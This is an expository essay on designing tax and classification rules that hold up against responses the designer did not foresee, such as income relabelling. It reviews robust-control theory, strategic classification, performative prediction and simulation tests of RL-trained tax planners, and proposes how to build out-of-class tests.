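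The reason is that some tax schedules reward risk-taking. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 100 of income and zero above that. A worker with a safe income of 100 pays 50. If she finds a gamble that brings 0 or 200 with equal odds, her average income is the same, but her average tax falls to 25 and her average take-home pay rises from 50 to 75. Vairo's workers care only about the average, so she would take the gamble. A government that cannot rule out such gambles should not reward them. This result gives the general shape of the schedule, but the rates depend on how productivity is distributed and how much the government cares about inequality.

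### Income that the designer cannot measure

Carroll's guarantee covers structural responses, unlike worst-case training on a fixed list of actions. But it requires the principal to measure output correctly. When the plumber bills her customers through a company, part of what she earns no longer counts as earnings, and her gain is no longer tied to the government's. In the previous section's tax example, Carroll's result would guarantee revenue of at least 0.257 at a tax rate of two-thirds, given the effort costs that the assumed response implies, but relabelling reduced revenue to 0.161.

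Carroll's model can accommodate a limited amount of this. Suppose that an unlisted action can bring the agent a private benefit of up to $B$, such as income he conceals, net of any cost. The effect on the guarantee is the same as adding $B$ to the cost of every known action:

| Largest private benefit $B$ | Guarantee if he keeps half | Best share for the agent | Guarantee at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
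| 0 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 10 | 15 | 59% | 16.7 |
| 25 | 0 | 71% | 8.6 |
| 50 | 0 | 87% | 1.8 |

An agent who can take the known action and hide the whole output at no cost gains 75, and at $B=75$ no contract guarantees anything. Carroll therefore warns that the model does not suit cases where the agent might steal all the output. For smaller amounts the remedy is a lower tax, but to set it the government needs an upper limit on what people could gain by concealment, and that limit depends on the responses it cannot list.

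The argument also assumes that the agent correctly judges which action is best for him. If he misjudges his options, he may pick one worth less than $V$ to him, and then the bound on the principal's profit no longer holds. So the guarantee covers new actions by people who understand their situation, but not responses based on mistaken expectations.

### Distortions of a reference model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent approached the problem from the side of the model. Their version of *robust control*, a method from engineering, is for a policymaker who has one *reference model* and suspects that it is wrong in ways she cannot specify. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, write the criterion as

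$$V(f)=\min_{p}\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]+\lambda R(p\,\|\,q)\Bigr\},\qquad R(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)} .$$

Here $f$ is a policy, $u(f)$ is its score, and $q$ is the set of probabilities that the reference model gives to each outcome $s$. An imaginary opponent replaces $q$ with other probabilities $p$ to make the policy look as bad as possible, but incurs a penalty for the statistical distance $R$ between $p$ and $q$. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of distance, so a low $\lambda$ means that the policymaker has little trust in the model.

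The opponent does best by making $p(s)$ proportional to $q(s)\,e^{-u(s)/\lambda}$, which shifts probability towards bad outcomes. If a policy scores 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, its expected score is 9. With $\lambda=5$, the opponent raises the probability of the bad outcome from 0.1 to 0.45, and the policy's robust value is 7.5.

This is attractive here because the policymaker does not have to describe what might go wrong. She lists outcomes, such as levels of revenue, and the distortion stands for any cause. The first of two difficulties is that if the reference model gives an outcome a probability of zero, the formula leaves it at zero, however small $\lambda$ is. A reference model that rules out relabelled income therefore rules it out in every distortion.

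The other difficulty is that the distortion has no particular direction. Suppose that the reference model predicts the revenue from each tax rate with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is $\sigma$. The minimum then works out as

$$V=\text{predicted revenue}-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}.$$

The deduction is the same at every rate, so the policymaker chooses the same tax as she would if she trusted the model completely. She has allowed for revenue being lower than predicted, but not for the shortfall being larger at high rates, which is what relabelling causes. If $\sigma$ is larger at high rates, the criterion favours lower rates, but only because someone already knew that the model was less reliable there.

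### Sims's objection and the replies to it

Sims (2001), in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, criticised the use of worst-case methods in monetary policy, partly because they can lead to irrational choices. A worst-case reasoner can violate the *sure-thing principle*, which says that someone who would prefer one option whether or not an event occurs should prefer it before finding out. Over a series of separate choices, such a reasoner can accept bets that are certain to lose money in total. Sims saw no reason to recommend such reasoning to a central bank, though he thought worst-case calculations useful for revealing beliefs that policymakers might not have considered.

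His other complaint, which matters more here, is that the studies he examined were careful about a model's coefficients but took for granted things that were just as uncertain and more important, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run and whether an economy can fall into a deflationary spiral. Policymakers might then be "misled by the rhetoric of robustness" into neglecting these awkward questions.

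A small problem in his paper shows how a technically correct treatment of uncertainty can miss the main effect. A policymaker wants to produce an effect of size $y$ with an instrument $x$, and each unit of $x$ has an uncertain effect with mean $\bar a$ and variance $\sigma_a^2$. The best setting is

$$x=\frac{\bar a}{\bar a^2+\sigma_a^2}\,y .$$

With $\bar a=1$ and $\sigma_a^2=0.25$ (invented values), she should set $x=0.8y$. If $y$ rises from its normal value of 10 to 11, the right setting is 8.8. But if her model describes only departures from normal, she keeps the usual setting of 10, applies the factor of 0.8 only to the extra unit, and arrives at 10.8. The models that Sims criticised were written in terms of departures from normal.

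Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues offer an answer to the complaint about rationality. They start from a decision-maker who has several models, each with a scientific or economic rationale, and fears that none of them is correct. They derive a criterion from axioms about how such a person ranks options. It is the same as Hansen and Sargent's, except that the opponent's penalty depends on the distance to the nearest of the models. Sims's preferred alternative, an explicit probability distribution over models, doesn't remove the underlying problem, because it gives no weight to a model that nobody has included.

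In their framework, as $\lambda$ grows without limit, the opponent can no longer leave the set of models, and the criterion becomes the ordinary worst case over the set. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call this attitude neutral towards misspecification. A designer who trains against the worst model in the set is therefore cautious about which model is true but ignores the possibility that all of them are false.

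But allowing for false models does not by itself account for everything the models omit. The most common measures of distance, including $R$, assign an infinite penalty to any event that has zero probability in every model in the set. The general theory allows other distances, but the modeller still has to choose one and include the event among the possible outcomes.

Sims's complaint about narrowness is harder to answer. Carroll and Vairo avoid it in one respect, because they allow for every possible action, and uncertainty about actions matters most for their problem. However, Vairo reports that earlier work applying Hansen and Sargent's approach to taxes found that a little uncertainty about the distribution of productivity can make the best tax *less* progressive. Uncertainty about people's options has the opposite effect. A government that asks only for a "robust" tax could therefore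 be advised to make its tax more or less progressive, depending on what it is unsure about.

### Rules that people try to satisfy

Computer scientists have studied a narrower version of the problem, called *strategic classification*. A designer publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, such as loan applicants, and people change their applications, at some cost to themselves, to be accepted. Much of this work assumes that the designer knows the cost. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, asked how a designer who doesn't know the cost should choose a rule with only one chance to do so.

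Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone whose honest credit score is at least 600. She believes applicants can raise their scores by up to 50 points, so she sets the bar at 650. If they can add 60 points, people with honest scores from 590 to 599 also get in. If they can add only 40, applicants with honest scores from 600 to 609 are rejected. She cannot protect herself simply by assuming that people are very good at gaming the rule, because a higher bar excludes people she wants to accept.

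How much this matters depends on how many applicants lie in the ten-point gap. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that for any two different costs of the kind they study, there is some population in which a rule that makes no mistakes under one cost does no better than chance under the other. That population is contrived, but they also analyse a more ordinary case in which the scores of good and bad applicants follow two bell curves. If the centre of each curve lies two standard deviations from the dividing line, a rule based on the correct cost misclassifies 2.3% of people. An error of one standard deviation in estimating how far people can move adds 5.7 percentage points, and an error of two adds 22.7. When people can manipulate many features, small errors about each can add up until the rule does little better than chance.

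Their remedy is to train for the worst case over a set of costs. They give efficient algorithms for this and prove that the result approaches the best possible worst case. As with worst-case training in general, the bound still holds if the cost changes but stays within the set. It also assumes that people act in their own best interest and can only change the listed features, so it does not cover an applicant who splits one large loan into several small ones, each below the size at which the lender checks carefully.

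*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) proves that if a learner knows the parameters of people's response only to within a margin $\epsilon$, an error proportional to $\epsilon$ remains no matter how many records she has from before the rule took effect.

### Fitting a model of the response

The designer can learn more if she is allowed to try out several rules first. Research on *performative prediction* covers any situation where the choice of a rule $\theta$ changes the data, so that people generate data from a distribution $D(\theta)$. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, analyse a procedure with three steps: deploy a range of rules at random, fit a model of $D$ to what happens, and choose the rule that is best according to the fitted model. They allow the model to be wrong. If $L(\theta)$ is the average loss under rule $\theta$, then the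 chosen rule $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$L(\hat\theta)-\min_\theta L(\theta)\;\le\;2\,(\text{misspecification error}+\text{statistical error}).$$

The statistical error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of observations $n$ grows. The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all possible rules, between the true loss and the loss according to the best-fitting model, and more observations don't reduce it.

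Lin and Zrnic nevertheless defend using wrong models, with good reason, because methods that assume no model of the response learn very slowly. For a rule with five adjustable numbers, one such method needs about 64 times as much data to halve its error, whereas halving the statistical error described above takes about four times as much. In their simulations, the plug-in method quickly settled at a loss somewhat above the optimum, while a model-free method was still improving slowly.

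Their bound also indicates how much unlisted behaviour a designer can tolerate. If a fraction $p$ of people behave in a way the model does not describe, and losses lie between $-B$ and $B$, the excess loss with plentiful data is at most $4Bp$. For $p=5\%$ this is a tenth of the full range of losses. Once $p$ reaches one half, it equals the full range, so the bound rules nothing out. The bound therefore limits the harm from an unforeseen loophole that few people use, but not from one that is profitable for everyone.

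These theories also bound the error from omitting a channel through which people respond. If the rule depends on several features and the model omits one that people can manipulate, the error is at most the strength of the response through that feature times the largest weight the rule can give it. This limits the damage in principle, but in practice a designer who has overlooked a channel has no estimate of how strongly people respond through it.

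A coin-flip example from the paper shows how such an error can go unnoticed. A forecaster announces a probability of heads, $\theta$, and her announcement influences the coin. With one choice of Lin and Zrnic's parameters, the true chance of heads is $0.5+0.1\theta+0.2\theta^2$, but her model contains only a straight-line effect, $0.5+\beta\theta$. After trying forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, she fits $\beta=0.25$, which makes 0.75 the best forecast under her model. When she announces 0.75, heads comes up 68.75% of the time, exactly as the model predicts. The model also predicts that a forecast of 1 would increase her loss (the average squared error) from 0.219 to 0.250, but that forecast would actually reduce her loss to 0.200.

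The straight line fits her earlier trials badly near 1, and she could discover this by checking the fit at each forecast separately. But the results under the rule she chose don't reveal the poor fit, as with the refitted tax in the previous section. More recent work also depends on the model class. In *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026), the gap between the model-based optimum and the true one disappears when the true response is in the class. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), describes a variant that guards against the worst case among response models close to the best guess, so it doesn't cover a response far from that guess.

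### Revising the rule after deployment

The remaining option is to observe how people respond instead of predicting it, which is the only way to get some information. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) considers applicants who respond to a rule by actually improving, for instance by learning more, and not just by appearing better. The designer then needs to know people's outcomes after they respond, which she cannot observe until the rule is in force. The paper's learning guarantee assumes that she can obtain this information, as in a controlled trial.

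Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, make no assumption about how rules shape behaviour. Responses may be arbitrarily strong and may jump suddenly when a rule crosses a threshold. If the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the rule's $d$ adjustable numbers, their algorithm needs about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ deployments, up to smaller factors, to find a *stable* mixture of rules with accuracy $\varepsilon$. The designer then draws a rule from the mixture each time she needs one. With earlier methods, the number of deployments grew as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, at high accuracy, no method can do much better in general.

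This looks like the protection that the earlier theories could not give, since an unlisted response is no obstacle at all. The catch lies in the word "stable". A rule is stable if no other rule would do better on the data that this rule produces. The definition ignores the fact that people would respond differently to a different rule. In the coin example, the stable forecast is the one that comes true:

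| Forecast | Chance of heads it produces | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (stable) | 0.65 | 0.228 |
| 0.75 (best according to the wrong model) | 0.69 | 0.219 |
| 1.00 (truly best) | 0.80 | 0.200 |

The method without assumptions does worst of the three, worse even than the wrong model. A tax rate would be stable if the government, taking people's present behaviour as given, had no reason to change it. Such a rate may still be a poor one if people are currently relabelling everything.

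The number of trials also matters. With ten adjustable numbers and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the expression $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comes to 69. Farina and Perdomo have in mind companies such as social media platforms, which might deploy a new model a few dozen times a year. A government that revises its income tax once a year would need most of a century for that many trials.

Their analysis also treats $D(\theta)$ as fixed, which means that people respond to a given rule in the same way whenever it is introduced. But one year's rule can change what responses cost the next year. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, give the example of American colleges that stopped requiring admission tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and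 extracurricular activities. A college that brought the tests back would face applicants whose costs were different from those of earlier applicants.

Alhanouti and colleagues model this as a two-stage choice. The first rule determines a set of possible costs for the second stage, and the designer picks the rule with the best result under the worst cost in that set. In experiments with artificial data and with data based on college admissions, a designer who took this into account did somewhat worse in the first stage but better overall, partly by steering costs so that gaming became less worthwhile. This model is closer to Lucas's point than one with a fixed set of costs, because the range of possible behaviour depends on the policy. The designer still has to know which features people can change and how the set of costs depends on the rule.

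Whether policymakers can rely on observing responses instead of predicting them therefore depends on how much harm a response does before policy can change. Carroll's guarantee fails when relabelling makes the measurement of income inaccurate, but a tax authority can still see the fall in revenue. If the authority can change the rate quickly, and if people then go back to their old behaviour, it may be acceptable to lose revenue for a few quarters while learning about a response that nobody foresaw.

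Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld list situations where this doesn't work. Repeated deployment may be too costly or impossible, as in financial regulation, or experiments may be unethical, as with testing in schools. In an epidemic, a vaccination policy has to work at once, and in environmental conservation a single bad round can do great harm. Theorems about repeated learning usually bound the total or average loss over many rounds, so they can hold even if one round is a disaster.

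Delay matters most when a response spreads. Suppose that a new *avoidance channel*, a way for people to escape the intended effect of a policy, costs the treasury 1% of its revenue in the first quarter, and that this loss doubles each quarter. The total loss is 3% of a quarter's revenue if the government closes the channel after two quarters, but 63% if closing it requires a new law and takes six. A guarantee like Carroll's is most valuable during this delay, before there is anything to learn from, but it does not hold if the new channel works by hiding income.

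## Simulation tests of policies trained for robustness

Researchers can easily use simulators to test how a trained policy copes with unfamiliar people. They train the policy on some populations, apply it to others and measure how much worse it performs. An *out-of-class test* would use populations whose actions, expectations or institutions appear in no training model. Most published experiments are less demanding, because the simulated people in the test either took part in the training or differ from those who did in one or two parameters.

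### The AI Economist

Zheng and colleagues built the AI Economist to set taxes in a small simulated world called Gather-Trade-Build. Four or ten workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade with each other, and build houses that earn them coins. They differ in building skill, so the most skilled learn to build and the others learn to gather materials and sell them. Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of every year, a planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers.

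The workers and the planner both learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). A worker's reward rises with her coins after tax and falls with her labour. The planner's reward is either the workers' average well-being, with extra weight on those who earn little, or equality multiplied by total income. Training both at once is unstable, because the best behaviour for each keeps changing as the other learns. Zheng and colleagues therefore train the workers first, gradually introducing the penalty for labour and then exposing them to a wide variety of random taxes. Only later do they let the planner optimise the taxes.

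This procedure trains the workers on randomised taxes, so they learn a sensible response to almost any tax schedule, but it trains the planner on only one kind of worker.

The main comparison is with the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which computes optimal tax rates from the distribution of incomes and their elasticity (how strongly they respond to tax). In a simple economy where each worker makes a single decision and the formula is correct, the AI Economist found nearly the same rates. In Gather-Trade-Build with four workers, its taxes scored 12% higher than the formula's on equality times total income and 8% higher on average well-being. With ten workers, the margins were 8.6% and 2%.

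One reason for the advantage is that the Saez formula treats workers as independent, so it leaves out how a tax on one worker affects what others earn. When the planner raises the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone. The price of materials falls, and the two least skilled workers earn less, although the higher rate does not apply to them. A standard regression on the simulated tax records puts the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula gives the best results with a value of about 3. In the flat-tax example of the earlier section, where the best rate is $1/(1+e)$, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 would lower the tax from 53% to 25%. A wrong parameter value can partly make up for a missing mechanism, but Zheng and colleagues used the best elasticity for the formula in their comparison, and it still lost by 12%.

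Workers with high incomes also learned to game the tax by shifting work, and therefore income, from one year to another. Suppose the rate is 10% on income up to 40 coins, 50% between 40 and 160, and 10% above that. (These figures are invented, but the AI Economist's schedule also had higher rates in the middle.) A builder who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 128 in total. If she earns 40 in one year and 280 in the next, she pays only 80. Uneven earnings cannot reduce the total when rates never fall as income rises, and Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under a version of the American federal schedule.

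Nobody programmed this behaviour, and the learned taxes did better than the formula despite it. It is good evidence for simulations in which people learn, since a model with fixed rules for labour would not have produced it. But the response was within the model class, because the workers could already choose when to work. It would be a structural response for a designer whose models cover only a single year, because no setting of a one-year model lets workers move income between years. Learning agents can therefore reveal responses that the modeller did not foresee, as long as they can build them from the actions the modeller supplied. Zheng and colleagues point out that their workers had no way to hide income, so tax evasion could not emerge.

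Their statement that the system does not suffer from the Lucas critique depends on this kind of adaptation. They also write that their conclusions are not meant for the real world. Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices?*, a commentary on the project, says that what the agents learn can only be as informative as the simulated economy is accurate.

All of these results come from workers who trained alongside the planner, so they show how well the method optimises taxes for a known population but not how those taxes would perform for another. The learned schedules seem closely fitted to their setting. Zheng and colleagues found that the typical distance between two schedules was 0.15 for repeated runs in one setting and 0.57 for runs in different settings. On one map, the rates for upper-middle incomes depended on which workers started in the half with the resources. A follow-up, *Building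 a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), listed domain randomisation and adversarial methods among the techniques that could make such policies more robust.

Later systems extend the approach but keep this kind of evaluation. Evans and colleagues also simulate households that adapt to each new tax, and they compare the learned taxes with no taxes for those same households. Their framework, ADAGE, can also search for damaging conditions by rewarding the leader for lowering the households' well-being. But the search covers only the parameters that the modeller lets the leader change.

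In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) let a language model try out candidate taxes in a simulated economy fitted to real data before it chose one. Under a pandemic-like shock, simulated GDP was 10.29% higher than when the language model chose without trying out the taxes first. The simulated households learned by imitating household records, and their distribution of consumption overlapped with the observed one by 94.9%. The match is impressive, but the households imitate past behaviour, which Lucas warned against relying on when policy changes. Mi and colleagues list shifting expectations and evolving institutions among the obstacles to modelling an economy this way.

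### Taxpayers with different preferences

Zhao and colleagues tested worst-case training in the same Gather-Trade-Build economy, with four workers. During training, each worker's reward mixes self-interest with sabotage:

$$\hat u_i=\frac{\lambda_i u_i-u_0}{1+\lambda_i},$$

where $u_i$ is the worker's own payoff, $u_0$ is the planner's, and $\lambda_i$ sets the balance. At the starting value of 20, the worker pursues almost nothing but her own payoff. At a value of 1, she gives as much weight to harming the planner as to helping herself. The procedure keeps adjusting $\lambda_i$ to limit how much of her own payoff she gives up, and the slack $\varepsilon$ sets that limit. The planner therefore learns against people who do as much damage as they can while staying close to their own interests.

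The training workers had a risk aversion of $\eta=0.23$, where a higher $\eta$ means that extra coins lose their value faster. The test workers had a different $\eta$ or behaved more randomly. A parameter $\alpha$ controls the randomness, by rewarding workers for being unpredictable as they learn, and it was 0.025 in training. The scores are equality times total income:

| Policy | Familiar workers | Risk aversion 0.11 | Risk aversion 0.19 | Risk aversion 0.27 | Randomness 0.25 | Randomness 2.5 |
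|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 |
| US federal rates | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | 270 | 121 |
| Saez formula | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 |
| Original AI Economist | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 |
| AI Economist trained on the workers in the test | 386 | 683 | 543 | 137 | 263 | 135 |
| Robust method | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 |

A small change in one parameter, workers' risk aversion, made the original AI Economist's taxes harmful. With the more risk-averse workers ($\eta=0.27$), the AI Economist scored 123, compared with 162 for an economy without taxes.

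But the fall from 386 to 123 overstates the effect of unfamiliarity. Every policy scores much lower with these workers; the Saez formula, for example, drops from 381 to 189. An AI Economist trained on these workers scored only 137, which is hardly distinguishable from 123 given error margins of 10 and 13 points. So the method seems to do badly with these workers even after training on them.

The robust method raised the score to 164. This is clearly higher than the original AI Economist's score, but it only matches the score without taxes and is lower than the Saez formula's.

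Zhao and colleagues write in a caption that their method performs "within standard error of top-1 on all agent types". Their figures support this only for the familiar workers, where the error ranges of the robust method (375 ± 9) and the original AI Economist (386 ± 2) barely meet. The robust method trails the best score by 37 points at $\eta=0.11$, by 29 at $\eta=0.19$ and by 25 at $\eta=0.27$, and each gap is larger than the two error margins combined. The claim also fails, though narrowly, for the two more random types, where the method trails by 4 points with margins of 2 and 1.

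The standard in the caption is demanding because several of the best scores belong to planners trained on the same workers used in the test. Apart from these planners, the robust method did best at $\eta=0.11$ and $\alpha=2.5$, and nearly tied for first at $\eta=0.19$. But an AI Economist trained on workers with $\eta=0.19$ beat it at $\eta=0.11$, by 665 to 646, and equalled it at $\alpha=2.5$, though that planner had trained on neither type. The robust method averaged 94.8% of the best score across the six columns, and the Saez formula averaged 94.7%. Both reached 87% in their worst columns. The original AI Economist averaged 91% and reached 65% in its worst column. Worst-case training therefore made the learned taxes much more dependable, and brought them about level with the Saez formula, which involved no such training.

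Zhao and colleagues trained nine planners with each method and dropped the six that scored lowest in evaluation, because some runs failed to stabilise. The scores in the table therefore describe the best third of the runs. They did this for every method, so the selection need not favour any of them, but it hides the bad outcomes that robust training is supposed to prevent.

For the robust method alone, they used validation runs with $\eta=0.27$ to choose the nine planners from up to fifteen candidates and the slack from five values. The robust method had therefore already been selected for its performance with that type of worker, but it still lost to the Saez formula there. They chose a slack of $-30$. Taken literally, a negative slack shrinks the set of responses to less than the exact equilibria, whereas Proposition 1's guarantee of protection against imperfectly rational people requires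 a larger set.

The method did better in a second experiment, an abstract game in which a leader and three followers each choose repeatedly among seven positions with randomly generated payoffs. The test followers were ordinary, risk-averse or hostile. A hostile follower's reward was her own payoff minus $Q$ times the leader's. With a slack of 50, the robust leader scored within the error margins of the best score against all five types of follower. Against the most hostile followers ($Q=1$), it scored $-53$, compared with $-232$ for a leader trained in the ordinary way and $-47$ for one trained on those followers.

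This is good evidence that worst-case training works as intended inside the class. Hostile followers were close to those the leader had trained against, because the training reward above is proportional to $u_i-u_0/\lambda_i$, the reward of a hostile follower with $Q=1/\lambda_i$.

The test taxpayers that Zhao and colleagues call "previously unseen" differ from the training taxpayers only in risk aversion and randomness. They move, gather, trade and build under the same rules, and have no additional actions. Because the differences are parametric, the results do not directly test structural responses. They do show that good performance in training does not reliably predict performance even with a similar population, which is a reason for caution about populations that differ more.

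### Unforeseen shifts in a macroeconomic simulator

The strongest evidence that robust training can protect a policy against kinds of change it wasn't trained on comes from Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They used a complex simulator with households, firms, a central bank and a government. According to their abstract, policies from ordinary reinforcement learning became noticeably less effective after small changes to the simulator. They then tried several kinds of adversarial training, in which an opponent disturbs the simulation while the policy learns. The resulting policies withstood the kinds of shift used in training and also "unforeseen types of shifts". Aldo Glielmo of the Bank of Italy, one of the four researchers, presented the work to academics and central bankers at the European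 Central Bank's *Agent-Based Modelling for Policy (ABM4Policy) workshop* (2025).

This result goes further than the tax experiments of Zhao and colleagues, because a new type of shift is a harder test than a new value of a familiar parameter. How much further depends on what the shifts were, which the abstract does not specify. Suppose the opponent in training changed how quickly firms adjust their prices, and the test changed how much households save. The type of shift would be new to the policy, but it would still be a change to one of the simulator's parameters. If the test instead let households move savings into a foreign currency, which they could not do in any training run, the response would be structural. The phrase "unforeseen types of shifts" could describe either case.

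Training against one type of shift could plausibly protect a policy against another. An opponent exposes policies that work only if some quantity stays within narrow limits. A policy with a wider margin survives that opponent, and the same margin may help when something else pushes the quantity in the same direction. In the earlier tax example, assuming that people respond very strongly to tax led to a rate of 35%, which also happened to stop people relabelling their income. Agrawal and colleagues may have found a general version of this effect. That would be a real benefit, but it would protect only against responses that harm the policy through a weakness the opponent had already exposed. If people could relabel their income for free, the 35% tax would fail too.

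### Forecasting under a changed policy rule

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, measured the benefit of broad training more precisely, but for programs that predict an economy rather than policies that steer it. Central banks commonly use DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) models, which derive the behaviour of households and firms from their goals and expectations, then simulate how the economy reacts to shocks. When the government or central bank adopts a new rule, the economist solves the model again, and the simulated households and firms adjust their behaviour.

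Xu's benchmark, DSGE-Gym, uses such models to generate data for neural networks and simpler predictors. Each has to predict the next quarter from the present one and the coming shocks. The narrow training set contains 5,000 simulated quarters under one policy rule with shocks of ordinary size. The broad set also has 5,000 quarters, but 3,000 of them cover shocks of up to five times the ordinary size and 2,000 cover four other policy rules.

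In the simplest economy, the test raised government spending from about 20% to 25% of output and made its fluctuations last longer. A transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) had an error of 2.91 after narrow training and 0.30 after broad training, measured relative to the variables' usual variation. Under the original rule, the narrowly trained programs had errors between about 0.004 and 0.08. This is a small-scale example of the Lucas critique, since a program that predicts almost perfectly under one rule can predict very poorly under another.

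However, the broad training set included the rule used in the test. Xu acknowledges this and explains that the experiment shows what a structural model can contribute by generating data that history lacks. It does not show that a program can handle a rule absent from its training data. A stricter version of the benchmark withholds one rule from training, but Xu has not yet reported results for it. The experiment also lacks a control that generates broad data without an economic model, to test whether the economic structure matters or only the variety.

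The size of the gain also varied a great deal between economies:

| Change of rule in the test | Transformer, narrow training | Transformer, broad training | Linear predictor, narrow training | Linear predictor, broad training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Higher unemployment benefit | 4.23 | 0.15 | 5.68 | 0.02 |
| Carbon tax | 6.91 | 0.31 | 6.69 | 0.11 |
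| Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 | 18.88 | 0.03 |
| Stricter reaction to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Faster correction of public debt | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Central banks react to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Stricter reaction to inflation, large model of the euro area | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

In the first four rows, the new rule moves the economy to levels that the narrow training set never reached. A higher unemployment benefit, for example, permanently raises unemployment. Narrow training fails badly there, and broad training removes most of the error. In the other rows, the new rule mainly dampens fluctuations, so the economy stays near the levels in the narrow training set and there is little error to remove. Broad training did not improve the transformer in the exchange-rate test and made it worse in the model of the euro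 area, which has 230 variables. Xu attributes this to the network's fixed size, which forced it to spread its capacity too thinly. Broad training improved the linear predictor in every row.

Broad training also made the larger networks less accurate under the original rule. Although the broad set contained large shocks, training on it did not always improve predictions when shocks were large. With shocks five times their ordinary size, the transformer's error fell from 3.82 to 1.50 in the simplest economy, but rose from 4.40 to 6.52 in the one with a carbon tax and from 3.93 to 5.21 in the one with new firms.

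Broad training helps most when policy moves the economy far from its past. But it helps because the training data include the DSGE model's calculations of how people would behave under the new rule. Every household in that model chooses from a fixed set of options and forms expectations as the model prescribes. If real households did something else, such as taking a new tax as a sign of trouble ahead, the 5,000 quarters of data would not include that response. Xu warns that when the underlying model is wrong, the data it generates for unfamiliar situations can be "confidently wrong", and that nobody has records of those situations to check the data against.

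### How to build an out-of-class test

None of the experiments whose test conditions are known included a response that the simulator could not already produce. Such a test could be built with existing simulators. In Gather-Trade-Build, for example, a tester could let workers sell their houses through a company, subject to a fee and a flat 20% tax. The tester could also change workers' expectations by announcing a tax rise a year early and letting them stockpile materials in case taxes rise further. Or the tester could add a new institution, such as an adviser who sells tax schemes, which workers copy from their neighbours.

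A model in the class may still be able to reproduce the behaviour that a new feature creates, so the tester has to check for this at several tax rates. In the earlier example, where relabelling uses up 15% of income, an exponent of 1.29 reproduces the revenue of 0.161 at a tax of two-thirds. At a tax of 35%, the same exponent predicts revenue of 0.201, but the government would collect 0.282. The mismatch shows that the response is structural, which a comparison at a single rate would not have revealed.

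The simulated workers then need time to relearn, because those trained without the new option will not use it at first. The tester should confirm that they take it up when they would gain from it. Reinforcement learning may exaggerate their response. Brookings notes that artificial agents can help find loopholes but pursue their own advantage more relentlessly than any human would. A good test therefore varies how many people discover the scheme and how quickly it spreads.

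How profitable the response is matters even more. Take the same flat tax, with a true exponent of 0.5 and a 20% tax on relabelled income, and let the cost of relabelling vary. Randomised training chose a rate of 78%, worst-case training chose 67%, and worst-case training on a wider class chose 44%. They would raise:

| Income used up by relabelling | 78% tax | 67% tax | 44% tax | Best rate for a designer who knows about relabelling |
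|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.251 |
| 20% | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.310 |
| 30% | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.328 | 0.354 |
| 50% | 0.110 | 0.385 | 0.328 | 0.385 |
| 60% | 0.366 | 0.385 | 0.328 | 0.385 |

A tester who tried only a loophole cost of 50% would conclude that worst-case training protects against structural responses, because the 67% tax loses no revenue while the 78% tax loses most of its revenue. A tester who tried only 20% would conclude that neither kind of training helps. Each conclusion is right for the cost tested, but testing the whole range shows how cheap a loophole must be before each policy fails.

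The table also shows why the comparison needs a control for caution. At a cost of 30%, the 44% tax does far better than the higher rates, but a guess of 44% would have done equally well. To find out whether the training helped, the tester should compare the robust policy with an untrained one that takes about the same amount in tax. The other comparisons should include no taxes, the Saez formula, which held up well in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, and a policy trained with the new response included. The robust policy's shortfall against this last policy measures how much is lost by leaving the response out of training. Each policy should also be tested on a population without the new response. There, the 44% tax raises 15% less than the 67% tax, which is the revenue given up for protection.

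If the policy can revise its rates, the tester should record how much revenue it loses before it recovers, and whether it recovers at all, as well as its final score. In the earlier example, a designer who kept refitting the model settled at a rate where the model's predictions came true but revenue stayed low. That designer would have passed a test that measured only the accuracy of the predictions.

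One team should design the new responses, and another should train the policy without knowing them. The training team should publish its model class, choose every setting using only populations from that class, and fix the policy before the other team reveals anything. Both should report all runs, including those that failed to stabilise, since an unstable policy is also a risk for a government. Withholding one familiar type of variation from training, as in the stricter version of Xu's benchmark, would be a useful intermediate step, but it tests only transfer within the class.

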